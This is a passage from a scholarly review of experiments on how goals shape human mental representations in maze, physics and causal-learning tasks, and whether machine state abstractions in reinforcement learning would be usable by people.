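Suppose the program's designers switch it to the lamp reward, the lamp is green on half the trips, and the program can't learn to tell the colours apart. It can't average more than 0, because going through the door gains as often as it loses. A program that distinguishes the colours would average 0.405 from square 1, earning 0.81 on green trips and staying put on red ones. According to this objection, human construals and machine abstractions both depend on goals, but people select from a rich stock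 of representations, while the machine has permanently lost the distinctions it left out. Our ease with human construals would then tell us little about machine abstractions.

The best reply is that losing a detail makes a program inflexible but not hard to understand. A person who can tell red from green can also ignore the difference, so once she knows that the program merges the colours, she can predict its behaviour as well as before. The program, however, couldn't predict a person who stops at red lamps. The study with the notches gives the reply some support. The walkers who overlooked the notches had no gap in the wall to remember, yet most participants worked out what was missing from their picture of the grid.

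The loss may also be smaller than the objection implies. A Q*-abstraction specifies which states a program could merge without earning less reward, but a neural network that learns from the door reward might still respond differently to red and green. Experiments on real networks could test whether it does.

But the reply covers only machines whose distinctions are all ones that people also make. A program that never learned colours may have learned to separate states in some way that people have no concept for. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also suggests that higher-level abstractions depend on the lower-level ones a learner already has, as the shape of a shark depends on its having a spine. A program that never separated red from green can't form concepts that build on the difference, and people may find it harder to follow whatever it forms instead. So the objection survives in a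 changed form, because the distinctions a machine lacks are less of a danger than the concepts it forms without them.

### Other possible causes

If purpose is the main cause, changing only a system's purpose should make its abstractions much harder for others to use, and systems with very different hardware should be able to use each other's abstractions whenever they share a purpose. Other explanations lead to different predictions.

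Machine abstractions might also seem alien because machines have different limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. Go experts have found some AI programs' moves alien because they couldn't identify a goal behind them. Griffiths's explanation is that a player with little computation has to break the game into subgoals, whereas a program with plenty can choose a move for a small expected advantage many steps later. The program and its human opponent are both playing to win, so a difference in purpose can't explain the strangeness. However, the experts were describing their impressions, and nobody had tested whether they could learn to use the program's abstractions.

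The Rubik's cube shows the effect of memory. Researchers have used computers to find the shortest solution from every position, and none takes more than 20 moves. These solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet because they use intermediate goals, such as solving one side. No person could learn the table, but it hardly abstracts, so it isn't really an alien abstraction. Harwood makes the same point with the pixel game, where a system that didn't need to keep its program short could store an instruction for each of the 36 pixels and never form the idea of a top half. People may be unable to follow a machine because it has enough memory to do without abstractions.

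If limits are the main cause, a machine with limits like ours should form abstractions we can use, whatever its purpose, and giving it more memory or computation should make them less usable even if its purpose stays the same. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most in cases such as a space probe that has to act alone with little power and a slow link to Earth. Limited communication may also matter. People pass on what they know through language and teaching, so it helps if their abstractions can be explained. Programs can copy what they have learned directly to one another, so they don't need abstractions that can be explained.

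Differences in the senses might also make abstractions alien. Harwood imagines two systems with identical goals that differ only in their cameras, one colour and the other black-and-white. Only the first would form an abstraction for blue. Readers replied that such gaps can close. People can't see infrared or radio waves but now find both concepts useful, and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned to speak using her other senses.

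The available actions can also affect an abstraction, even actions that a good plan never uses. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes a world in which each state includes a location, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the present colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. The Q*-abstraction keeps the colour, because it affects the value of an action, but drops the counter. Without the colour-changing action, it could drop the colour too. If senses and actions are the main cause of alien abstractions, people should gain more from trying out the machine's sensors and controls, or a display that stands in for them, than from hearing what the machine is for.

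The last candidate is the range of tasks and data that a system has learned from. Walsh and colleagues propose a method that solves a sample of tasks, finds the features each one needs, and keeps every feature needed by at least one task. A program trained on both the door reward and the lamp reward would therefore keep the colour. Walsh and colleagues warn that a small sample can miss a feature that matters only in a rare task. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduces a class of abstractions with a guarantee for a whole distribution of tasks.

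People and machines also differ in how much experience they learn from. A person has less than a million hours, according to Griffiths, while AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human Go players, had several human lifetimes of simulated play. If tasks and data are the main cause of alien abstractions, a machine trained broadly on the kinds of things people deal with should form abstractions people can use, even if its purpose is unusual, and a machine trained narrowly should form puzzling ones even if its purpose is familiar.

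Del Rivo expects exotic physics from advanced machines. People would share the machines' purpose, since both would want the same answers to scientific questions, but might still be unable to follow the concepts.

### Two tests for purpose

Researchers could isolate the effect of purpose by building systems that have the same purpose but differ in memory, sensors and training data, and testing whether they can use each other's abstractions. They would replace the groups of states one system has formed with those of another and measure how much reward it loses. They would then repeat the test with systems that differ only in purpose. If the losses are small in the first test and large in the second, purpose is the better explanation.

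The systems must learn their own abstractions, because two programs that observe the same states, serve the same reward and merge as many states as the Q* rule allows will form identical groups by definition, which would prove nothing. The test also doesn't measure whether people can use the abstractions, since two machines might easily use each other's even if no person could use either.

The other test is to tell people the machine's purpose. Participants could see examples of which states a machine treats alike, then sort new states or predict its next action. Some would see only the examples, some would also hear the true purpose, and some would hear a false one, in case any explanation makes people try harder. For example, someone who learns that the corridor program merges squares 1 and 2 when the lamp is red, but not when it is green, may be puzzled until she hears that going through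 the door on red reduces the reward by 1. The true purpose has to be the one the machine's reward actually expresses, because a participant who hears only that the designers want the program to leave the corridor would remain puzzled.

Honeybees are a rough precedent. A bee's dance can indicate that there are flowers with nectar some 40 metres away, and people can learn what the dance means from a description, although bees have different senses, brains and needs. Harwood objects that working out the dances took years of study, and that only someone who values understanding bees would acquire their abstractions. But an abstraction that people can learn from a description isn't alien under the working definition, however long it took to find that description.

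If participants who know a machine's true purpose do no better than those who see only examples, the cause may be the machine's limits, senses or training, or participants may be unable to understand the purpose. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking participants to predict the machine's choices between simple outcomes they can already describe. If they predict these well but still can't sort new states, they understand the purpose, and the difficulty has another cause.

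## Experiments on planning in mazes

One premise of the argument about alien abstractions is that people's construals depend on their goals, and much of the direct evidence for this comes from mazes. Ho and colleagues ran a series of online experiments in which people moved a blue dot past obstacles to a goal square. They compared what people noticed and remembered with what a planner should keep in mind according to value-guided construal. They preregistered the main predictions, so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

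### Which obstacles people noticed

Each maze was a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Black walls formed a plus sign in the middle, and blue obstacles shaped like Tetris pieces lay around them, seven per maze in the first experiment. The whole maze was visible before the first move and while participants planned, so if they were unaware of an obstacle, it wasn't because they had never come across it.

In the first experiment, 161 participants each crossed 12 mazes. A green square on the goal shrank whenever they paused, and they earned 10 cents for each maze they finished before it vanished. After each maze, they saw it again with its seven obstacles highlighted one at a time, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of each obstacle they had been at any point. The researchers converted these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

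The model gives each obstacle a probability of being in the planner's construal. When this probability was one standard deviation higher, people's awareness ratings were 0.133 higher on average. Ho and colleagues also ran a cruder check on the 84 obstacles in the 12 mazes, comparing whether the model's probability was above 0.5 with whether the average awareness rating was above 0.5. The effect size, w, was 0.52. For two yes-or-no variables, w behaves like a correlation, so the model was a good but far from perfect guide to what people noticed.

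Because these ratings came after the trip, they could reflect the trip and not the plan. Someone who squeezes past a wall may report being aware of it even if she never considered it beforehand. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 162 participants, in which the obstacles disappeared from the screen at the first step but still blocked the way. People had to plan the whole route in advance, so the green square now took a minute to shrink to give them time. On a random half of the trials, the researchers stopped people after two steps and asked for the ratings immediately. The effect was nearly the same on complete trips (0.115) as on interrupted ones (0.106), so walking the route can't be the main cause.

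### Decisive obstacles far from the path

People might also just notice whatever lies close to their route. Obstacles that change the best route are often right beside it, so this habit would produce ratings much like the model's predictions. To separate the two explanations, Ho and colleagues designed four "critical mazes", in which some obstacles determine the best route but lie far from it. This can happen when an obstacle blocks what would otherwise be the shortest route, so the traveller has to go through a distant part of the maze instead.

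Each of 156 participants crossed the four mazes twice, in rotated or mirrored versions, and the obstacles again disappeared at the first step. Half rated their awareness as before, and the other 78 took a memory test. They saw the grid with one green and one yellow obstacle, said which had been in the maze, and rated their confidence. The memory test has a right answer, unlike an awareness rating, which relies on a person's opinion of her own attention.

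The model predicted awareness, confidence and accuracy alike. The researchers then fitted the version in which the planner revises her construal as she goes, choosing the noise settings that best matched each measure. This version accounted for 87% of the variation between obstacles in how accurately people remembered them, compared with 53% for the awareness ratings in the first experiment. Some of the gap may be due to the mazes, because the critical mazes include obstacles chosen to make the model's predictions stand out.

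### Looking and walking without planning

People may remember some obstacles because of their shape or position, and others because of the moves they made near them. To measure these effects, Ho and colleagues asked the same questions of new participants who had not planned a route.

In the perception control, participants saw the same pictures as people in the planning experiments, each for as long as a particular planner had studied it before moving. Their only task was to press the spacebar if a red dot appeared. In the execution control, participants retraced a particular planner's route by collecting "breadcrumbs" that appeared every two steps, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. For the memory test on the critical mazes, 88 people took part in the perception control and 80 in the execution control.

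If an obstacle is simply easy to remember, these participants should remember it too. The researchers first used the average control response for each obstacle to predict the planners' responses, then checked whether adding the model improved the prediction. It did for all three measures, but the model's coefficient fell proportionally much less for memory accuracy (from 0.648 to 0.58) than for confidence (from 0.104 to 0.039) or awareness (from 0.175 to 0.054). So much of people's reported confidence and awareness probably comes from how the obstacles look or from the walk itself. The accuracy results are better evidence that planning shaped the representation.

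### Uncovering obstacles one at a time

Memory tests measure what is left after planning, so Ho and colleagues designed an experiment to observe planning as it happened. Participants could see the start and the goal, but each obstacle was hidden unless the mouse pointer was over it. Once they began to move the dot, they could not uncover any more obstacles. In this experiment, 167 people were tested on the original mazes and 179 on the critical ones.

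The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they kept the pointer on each. When the probability it assigned to an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, people who uncovered that obstacle kept the pointer there about 17% longer in the original mazes and 45% longer in the critical ones. Forgetting can't explain this, because the researchers recorded attention directly and asked no questions afterwards.

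However, this method changes the task. People can't tell whether a hidden obstacle is relevant until they uncover it, so some of their uncovering is exploration, which they don't need when the whole maze is in view. The time they spend looking at an obstacle after finding it is probably closer to what the model describes.

### Ten other predictors

Even with these precautions, a different mental process might produce the same pattern of attention, so Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors.

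Two of these accounts treat attention as a by-product of search. A program given the whole maze searches for a route from the start, trying promising squares first. An obstacle gets a hit each time the search reaches a square next to it and the obstacle is between that square and the goal. If people search like this, they should notice obstacles in dead ends near the start, even when those obstacles don't affect the final route.

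Another two measures come from the successor representation, a theory in which a planner encodes each place by the places they are likely to visit from there. One is how much an obstacle overlaps with the squares the planner would probably cross if the maze were empty. The other is the obstacle's distance from a bottleneck, a narrow link between two well-connected regions. The remaining six are the obstacle's distances from the path, the start, the goal, the central walls and the centre of the grid, and the step at which people came closest to it.

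Ho and colleagues put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed them one at a time, and measured how much worse the fit became. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower when a model fits well with few predictors. A large rise in AIC means the other predictors couldn't make up for the removed one. The table shows these rises, which are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the measures differ in type and in the number of responses.

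| Measure | Value-guided construal | Distance from the path | Largest rise among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 499 | 1,080 | 94 (central walls) |
| Awareness, planned in advance, complete trips | 280 | 508 | 72 (bottleneck) |
| Awareness, planned in advance, interrupted trips | 204 | 244 | 96 (bottleneck) |
| Memory accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | 1 (goal) |
| Memory confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 0 | 9 (centre of the grid) |
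| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | 40 (step of closest approach) |
| Uncovered or not, original mazes | 292 | 163 | 95 (search) |
| Time uncovered, original mazes | 175 | 0 | 113 (bottleneck) |
| Uncovered or not, critical mazes | 181 | 15 | 94 (overlap) |
| Time uncovered, critical mazes | 249 | 19 | 38 (centre of the grid) |

Value-guided construal is the best or second-best predictor in every row, and distance from the path is the main alternative. In the original mazes, distance predicts awareness better than value-guided construal does, by a factor of about two in the first experiment. Distance is a slightly better predictor even on the interrupted trips, when people had taken only two steps, so its effect can't come only from walking past obstacles. People seem to keep in mind some obstacles along their route that they don't need for planning, perhaps as landmarks. But distance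 barely helps explain accuracy or confidence in the critical mazes, where decisive obstacles are far away.

The search programs add little to predictions of what people remember or report being aware of. They help most in predicting which obstacles people uncover in the original mazes, a task that forces people to explore. This is good evidence against the idea that people remember obstacles only because they encountered them while searching the full maze. However, Ho and colleagues tested only two search methods, and did not test the later just-in-time model of Chen and colleagues, which also ties attention to simulation.

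Ho and colleagues conclude that people "optimally balance" the complexity and usefulness of a representation. Their results more clearly support the weaker claim that an obstacle's usefulness for planning affects whether people represent it, even after allowing for its position and appearance. An ideal planner would ignore a useless obstacle however close it was to her route, so any effect of proximity would count against the stronger claim. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that people crossed mazes faster when their representations departed from the model's predictions, which also fits poorly with that claim.

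### Whether the goal made the difference

The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed from one maze to the next, so nobody saw the same obstacles under two different goals. The model uses the goal to calculate its predictions, so its success is indirect evidence that the goal matters. A more direct test would give two groups the same maze and starting square but different goals. If construals depend on goals, the groups should remember different obstacles, and each should best remember those that affect its own route.

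The perception control comes closest to testing whether people's representations change with their goal. Both groups looked at the same pictures for the same length of time, but one group planned while the other watched for a red dot. The usefulness of an obstacle helped predict the planners' memory of it, even after accounting for the control group's memory. But the control group had no reason to represent any obstacle, so the comparison shows that planning affects memory, but not how much memory would change if people planned for a different goal in the same place.

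Ho and colleagues also did not test whether people remember more obstacles when a short route matters more to them. In the first experiment, people earned the same 10 cents whether they took a short route or a long one, provided they kept moving. The researchers themselves set the model's trade-off between the number of steps and the number of obstacles remembered. An experiment could test the effect of the size of the reward by paying some people 10 cents and others 10 dollars for finding the shortest route.

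Every task was also to reach a square. People heading for the left-hand corner and the right-hand corner have different goals, but both need to know what blocks their way. Someone who wanted to photograph the maze or repaint its walls would need other kinds of information. The maze experiments therefore support goal-dependence within a narrow family of goals, and extending the conclusion to people with different purposes requires a further inference.

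Finally, memory and awareness are only indirect evidence of a construal. People can use an obstacle in planning and forget it a moment later, or remember one they never used. Mouse-tracking data avoid the problem of forgetting, but people may also move the mouse to explore. These measures have different weaknesses but mostly agree, which is reassuring.

### Simplifications that outlast their use

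People often keep the same construal when a task requires a new one, whereas an ideal planner who could change her construal with little effort would do so. In a classic experiment, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they think of the box only as a container for the tacks, an error that psychologists call functional fixedness.

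Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, explain such errors by two kinds of mental effort that people try to avoid. One is the effort of representing details, which is already part of value-guided construal. The other is the effort of switching from one kind of representation to another. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho gives the example of a pedestrian with a building in her way. She can think of it as a solid obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways that she might walk through. Thinking of it as solid is nearly always good enough, so she gets used to doing so and may overlook the hallways on the rare occasion when they would help.

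The researchers tested the explanation in two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults. The mazes contained notched blocks, similar to those in the study by Rane and colleagues. At first the notches were of little use, and people could plan well by treating each block as solid. In later mazes, the notches offered shortcuts. People tended to ignore the notches at first, as the original model predicts, but kept ignoring them after they became useful. A computer model that avoids both costs accounted for people's good and poor routes and their reaction times.

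An example with invented numbers shows how ignoring a shortcut can be reasonable. Suppose the notches save a person three steps in each maze, but keeping them in mind takes effort equal to two steps. If switching to a representation that includes the notches took no effort, she would gain the equivalent of one step per maze and should switch at once. If switching takes effort equal to four steps, she breaks even after four mazes and comes out ahead from the fifth. A person who expects three more mazes should therefore keep treating the blocks as solid, and so should one who considers each maze by itself.

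But people could also miss the shortcuts without weighing the effort of switching representations. After a run of mazes in which the notches didn't help, they may have come to expect that notches never help and stopped checking. On the first few mazes with shortcuts, this habit would lead to much the same routes as avoiding the effort of switching. Reaction times help distinguish the two explanations, because a person who hasn't noticed the notches has no reason to hesitate, while switching representations should take time.

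On either explanation, a construal depends on earlier tasks as well as the present one. Two people at the same spot in the same maze, with the same goal, may represent a block differently because one has crossed mazes where the notches were useful. An observer who knows only their goal would expect them to take the same route. The second premise of the argument about alien abstractions, that people's construals depend on their goals, is still plausible, but the dependence is looser than in the single-task formula.

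Fixedness also differs from lacking a concept. Ho notes that people who fail Duncker's problem readily accept the solution when they hear it, and they knew all along that a box can be tacked to a wall. Their construal omitted that use, so a hint can help them, but a hint would not help a corridor program that had never learned to tell red lamps from green.

### Choosing how finely to observe

In the mazes, people decide which objects to include in their mental representation. People can also decide how precisely to represent something, as when a cook judges an oven to be "hot" without caring about the exact temperature. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) gave 70 people a task that let them choose the level of precision.

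Participants played an alchemist with a set of flasks, each of which had a temperature, a colour and a weight. Hidden causal rules linked the flasks, so changing a property of one could change a property of another. Each of the four tasks showed three or four of the eight flasks. At every step, participants chose how finely to observe, then raised or lowered one property of one flask. The underlying values ran from 1 to 16. A fine observation sorted them into eight levels, a medium one into four, and a coarse one into "low" and "high". After up to 20 steps, participants reported the causal links they had found and then had to bring particular properties to target levels, such as setting a flask's weight to level 3.

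The medium level was enough for reaching the targets, but the coarse level was not. Participants chose medium on 43% of their decisions, fine on 38% and coarse on 19%. Between the first task and the last, the share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46%, while coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%. This shift away from the simplest level suggests that participants cared about what the representation would let them do, and not only about keeping things simple.

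Dai and colleagues describe this as a move towards medium from both extremes. The evidence for a move away from fine is thin, because the share of fine choices fell only from 40.3% to 37.5%, which could easily be chance. Within a single task, coarse choices instead became more common in the second half, rising from 17.7% to 22.3%, while fine choices became rarer and medium stayed about the same. People may look closely while they learn how the flasks work and drop some of the detail afterwards.

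Medium observations didn't seem easier to handle. The typical decision took 7.6 seconds at the coarse and medium levels and 7.3 seconds at the fine level. People who used the medium level more also reached more of their targets, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24. Dai and colleagues also compared tasks done by the same person and found no reliable advantage in the tasks where they used the medium level more. So people who were better at the task in general may also have happened to prefer the medium level.

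The researchers compared several rules that might explain the choices. Their own rule, representational empowerment, favours representations that expand what a learner can model and plan for. In this task, it favours the observation level that lets her reach the most targets. A rival rule favours whatever reduces uncertainty most, whether or not the information is useful. In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted the choice of level best. But the analysis required assumptions about how participants updated their beliefs after each observation, and across the 12 versions the researchers tried, the typical advantage of their rule was close to zero.

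The flasks also share a weakness with the mazes, because the medium level was enough for everyone throughout. People who simply prefer the middle of three options would make many of the same choices. Dai and colleagues varied which level was most reliable, but only in computer simulations. Testing how the goal affects people would require giving one group targets for which "low" and "high" are enough, and another group targets that require all eight levels. If the groups then settled on different levels with the same flasks, the goal would be the obvious explanation.

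People were also slow to change levels. They repeated their previous choice on 67% of steps, compared with 46% when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's choices. Participants' latest observations had little influence on the level they picked next. This resembles the rigidity in the notched mazes, although here participants only had to select a different level at the start of the next step.

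## How a construal is formed: attention, simulation and brain activity

Value-guided construal specifies which obstacles an ideal planner would keep in mind, but not how people find them. Scoring every possible construal would take more work than planning with the whole maze, so people must do something simpler. Their method is likely to affect which obstacles they represent. Someone might remember an irrelevant obstacle because it stood beside a relevant one, or because she considered a route past it before choosing another. To predict what she represents, an observer would then need to know how she planned as well as what she wanted.

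### Attention spills over to neighbouring obstacles

Psychologists often compare visual attention to a spotlight that lights up one patch of a scene at a time. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues asked whether this spotlight affects which obstacles people notice in a maze. They reanalysed awareness ratings from two of Ho and colleagues' experiments and ran a new laboratory experiment with 35 people. The new participants had six seconds to plan a route before the obstacles disappeared. They had to keep their gaze on the centre of the maze, which an eye tracker checked, so they could shift only their attention to an obstacle.

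The researchers tested how well people's awareness of the other obstacles, ranked by distance, predicted their awareness of a given obstacle. In the first of the older experiments, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles, and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. People who noticed one obstacle therefore tended to notice its neighbours and overlook obstacles across the maze. The laboratory experiment showed the same pattern, with coefficients of 0.19 for the nearest obstacle and −0.29 for the farthest. The pattern remained after the researchers had subtracted the predictions of value-guided construal, so it does not seem to arise only because useful obstacles stand together.

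People can direct their attention to the left or right half of what they see, so they should find it easier to pick out the useful obstacles when most of them are on one side. In all three datasets, people's awareness matched the model's predictions more closely in such mazes. In the laboratory, people also solved these mazes faster and kept closer to the shortest route. This may explain the odd finding that people moved faster when their awareness departed from the model's predictions. The researchers suggest that factors outside the model, such as how one-sided the maze is, affect both.

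The same habit can mislead people. In three of the 12 one-sided mazes built for the laboratory experiment, participants on average paid more attention to the wrong side. Some people also favoured one side in mazes where the useful obstacles were evenly spread. This tendency was consistent across the two kinds of maze, with a correlation of 0.88 between how one-sided a person's awareness was in each. Two people with the same goal in the same maze can therefore form different construals because they distribute their attention differently.

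All this evidence comes from people's reports of their own awareness, and one reviewer would have preferred an objective measure, according to the comments published with the article. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied by comparing the measures that Ho and colleagues had collected. Obstacles with higher awareness ratings also tended to be remembered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.86. The ratings are probably a fair guide to which obstacles people represented, but they don't establish that the spillover affected people's routes.

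### A spotlight or a traced path

To build spillover into the model, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues average the probability that value-guided construal assigns to each obstacle with the probabilities of any neighbours within three squares. Suppose an obstacle with a probability of 0.9 has one neighbour, at 0.1. If both count equally, each ends up at 0.5, so people should notice the useless obstacle more than the original model predicts and the useful one less.

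This version fitted the awareness ratings better in all three datasets, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score similar to the AIC. The spotlight improved the BIC by 85 and 203 in the older experiments and by 71 in the new one. But it worsened the BIC by 42 in the new experiment's one-sided mazes, so the whole improvement in that experiment came from mazes where the useful obstacles lay on both sides.

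Another reviewer pointed out that the calculation is psychologically implausible, because it supposes that people first form the best representation and then corrupt it. The objection seems right, since a planner who followed these steps would do all the work of value-guided construal and then some more. The researchers suggest that attention comes first, as an early filter that narrows down the obstacles people go on to consider. They haven't yet modeled this, so the averaging rule is best read as describing how people's construals differ from the optimum, not how people form them.

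A third reviewer suggested that the apparent spotlight could be a by-product of finding a route. When people solve a maze by eye, they may trace a path from the start, and experiments on curve tracing suggest that attention spreads gradually along the traced line. Obstacles near each other will often border the same stretch of the path, so people would notice them together as they traced past both.

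Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that people often represent obstacles far from the route they take, including decisive ones, and that tracing alone can't explain this. They concede that their results don't rule out tracing altogether. Their reply counts against the idea that people trace only the route they finally follow, but it is weaker if people also trace routes they later abandon. A decisive obstacle far from the final path often blocks a tempting alternative, so someone who mentally traced that alternative would run into it.

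### Building a representation during simulation

The just-in-time model of Chen and colleagues turns this idea into a complete procedure. The planner begins with almost nothing in mind except the start, the goal and the walls that every maze shares. She plans a route as if there were no other obstacles, and then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate: she imagines moving one square along her route.
2. Look ahead: she checks the next square against the maze in front of her.
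3. Encode: if an obstacle is in the way, she adds it to her representation and plans a new route from where she is in her imagination.
4. Forget: she may drop obstacles that she added earlier, and the longer an obstacle has gone unused, the more likely she is to drop it.

The planner's construal is the set of obstacles she has included by the time her imagined path reaches the goal. She never has to compare construals, because she adds an obstacle only when it blocks that path. The maze serves as an external memory, which she can consult whenever she needs the next detail.

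In the grid with three walls, this procedure finds the same construal as value-guided construal with far less work. When the goal is to the east, the planner imagines walking straight towards it, meets wall A, adds it to her construal and plans a detour. If the detour avoids B and C, she never adds them, and she has made two plans instead of scoring eight construals. If the goal moves north, she meets B instead of A.

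The two models can make different predictions about the cyclist. Value-guided construal leaves out the gate on the quick ride and includes it when arriving before the library closes matters a great deal. The just-in-time model can do the reverse. On the quick ride, she may imagine riding along the towpath, reach the gate in her simulation and add it to her construal. When the library is about to close, the first route that comes to mind may be the main road. She then imagines arriving in time and stops simulating without having considered the gate.

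Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in their randomly generated grids, where the just-in-time model represented fewer objects on average. In one grid, the best construal contained every object, because a plan that ignored even a wall near the edge could get stuck behind it forever. The just-in-time model represented only about half the objects, since most of its simulated routes never went near the edge.

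### How well the models fit the maze data

To get predictions, Chen and colleagues ran the simulation many times with some randomness in the choice of route and counted how often each obstacle was in the representation at the end. They compared these frequencies with the data of Ho and colleagues. The just-in-time model correlated more strongly with the data on all nine measures than did the version of value-guided construal in which the planner revises her construal as she goes.

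The just-in-time model outperformed value-guided construal most in the experiments where obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. Its correlation with the probability of uncovering each obstacle was 0.88 in the original mazes and 0.95 in the critical ones, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. However, this task practically forces people to work the way the just-in-time model describes. They can't choose a construal in advance from obstacles they can't see, so they have to imagine a route and check what is in the way. When the whole maze was visible and people took a memory test, the models nearly tied, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

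The just-in-time model also has some freedom to fit the data. Two settings control its search for a route, one for the distance already covered and one for the distance left to the goal, and the researchers fitted them separately to each measure. In the critical mazes, the settings that best fit the awareness ratings make the search strongly favor squares near the goal, while those that best fit memory accuracy make it slightly favor squares farther away. These results are hard to reconcile with a single process, because both groups of participants had the same planning task and differed only in the questions they answered afterwards. The model may therefore be right that obstacles enter the construal during simulation but wrong about the search itself.

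### Objects that the ball touches

Since the mazes couldn't clearly distinguish the models, Chen and colleagues ran a physics task. Participants saw a ball above a set of fixed obstacles and had to predict where it would land. On a third of the trials, they then saw one obstacle in its original position and in a slightly shifted one, and said which was correct. The just-in-time loop works much as it does in the mazes. The person imagines the ball falling and adds each obstacle when the imagined ball comes close to it.

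In the first experiment, with 220 people, both models predicted memory well. The researchers therefore designed a second one, with 50 new participants and five buckets at the bottom, using two kinds of obstacle for which the models make opposite predictions. The ball was certain to hit the first kind, but would almost certainly have landed in the same bucket without it. It hit the second kind only about half the time, but each hit changed which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the second kind, because an accurate prediction of the bucket depends on it. The just-in-time model predicts better memory for the first, because the ball hits it in every simulation.

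People had better memory for obstacles that the ball was certain to hit than for obstacles that mattered more to the outcome. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal. The researchers kept the settings from the first experiment, so neither model was fitted to these results.

| What people did | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
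|---|---|---|
| Remembered obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered obstacles, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Remembered obstacles, first ball experiment | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Remembered obstacles, second ball experiment | 0.84 | −0.65 |

Chen and colleagues tested whether people remember these obstacles only because they looked at them while following the imagined ball. They told 100 participants that obstacles of one colour were solid and that the ball would pass through those of another colour, as if they were painted on the wall. Participants remembered solid obstacles better. The difference was clear for obstacles the ball would reach early in its fall, but the researchers found none for those it would reach late, so looking may explain part of the result.

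Another 100 people saw scenes with a teleporter, which makes a ball that touches its entrance reappear at its exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changes the ball's path but leaves the picture almost the same. People chose an obstacle's correct position 69% of the time when it was on the ball's path, but did no better than chance when it wasn't. This difference is hard to attribute to how the scene looked. But an obstacle off the path also doesn't help predict where the ball lands, so unlike the bucket results, the teleporter results aren't evidence against value-guided construal.

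A defender of value-guided construal could argue that the second ball experiment measures usefulness too narrowly. Chen and colleagues valued a prediction only by whether it got the bucket right. But participants watched a video of the ball actually falling after each guess, so some may have wanted to get the whole path right. For those participants, an obstacle that deflects the ball is useful even if the ball lands in the same bucket. An experimenter could test this by paying some people for predicting the bucket and others for predicting the path. If both groups remembered the same obstacles, the just-in-time account would be much stronger.

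### What the course of a simulation adds to the goal

Even if the just-in-time model is right, construals still depend on the goal, but indirectly. The goal determines where the imagined routes lead, and the reward affects which routes a person imagines. Those routes determine which objects she adds to her construal. Chance, such as which of two equally good routes she tries first, can therefore change her construal even when her goal and surroundings stay the same.

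This also suggests how people understand one another's construals. An observer who knows where someone is going can imagine the journey and meet much the same obstacles, without calculating what an ideal planner would represent. This method relies on her imagining routes in roughly the same order as the other person. Knowing a machine's purpose might help her less if the machine searches in a different order or considers thousands of routes at once. Nobody has tested this, but the search method may be another cause of alien abstractions.

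Chen and colleagues are cautious about how far their model extends. Their scenes were static except for one moving object, and contained at most a handful of relevant objects, all of which were close to the imagined path and stayed in view. In a familiar place, people may also rely on experience. Someone planning a route through her home town, for example, already has a useful set of landmarks in mind. The researchers suggest combining such stored construals with simulation. The role of forgetting is also uncertain, because the model best fitted the ball experiments with forgetting turned off.

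### The same objects under two goals

Brain recordings can help show what happens to the details a person leaves out, which memory tests don't settle. The person may keep a full representation and select from it, or the goal may change the representation itself. The most direct studies present the same objects or places under different goals, which no maze experiment has done so far.

In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 people to imagine that their cargo plane had crashed on a desert island. They could escape by lighting a fire that a rescue team would see, or by keeping a boat anchored until morning. On the first day, participants rated how useful each of 120 items from the wreck would be for each goal. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor, and the reverse is true of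 a safe. The two ratings had an average correlation of only 0.12, so the researchers could separate an item's usefulness for one goal from its usefulness for the other.

On the second day, participants lay in a scanner that measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. On most trials, they saw one item and imagined using it for the current goal. On the rest, they chose the better of two items. Their choices followed how useful they had judged each item to be for the current goal. Its usefulness for the other goal and the price they thought it would fetch had no detectable effect.

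The researchers then compared the patterns of activity for different items. In a large region at the back of the brain, which includes the areas that first process what people see, the same item produced similar patterns under both goals. In several parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, items produced similar patterns if they were about equally useful for the current goal, even if they were otherwise very different. When the goal was to light a fire, the wooden chair and the metal one would produce similar patterns in the visual region but different patterns in these prefrontal areas.

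These results suggest that people keep a stable representation of each item and add a goal-dependent one. But the division between sensory areas and the prefrontal cortex is less neat than Castegnetti and colleagues imply, because they also found patterns that followed usefulness in the fusiform gyrus and nearby regions, which help people recognise objects. Average activity in parts of the visual system also rose with an item's usefulness for the *other* goal. The researchers think that such items caught participants' attention because they had rated every item for both goals the day before. If so, the details that mattered to the other goal still had an effect.

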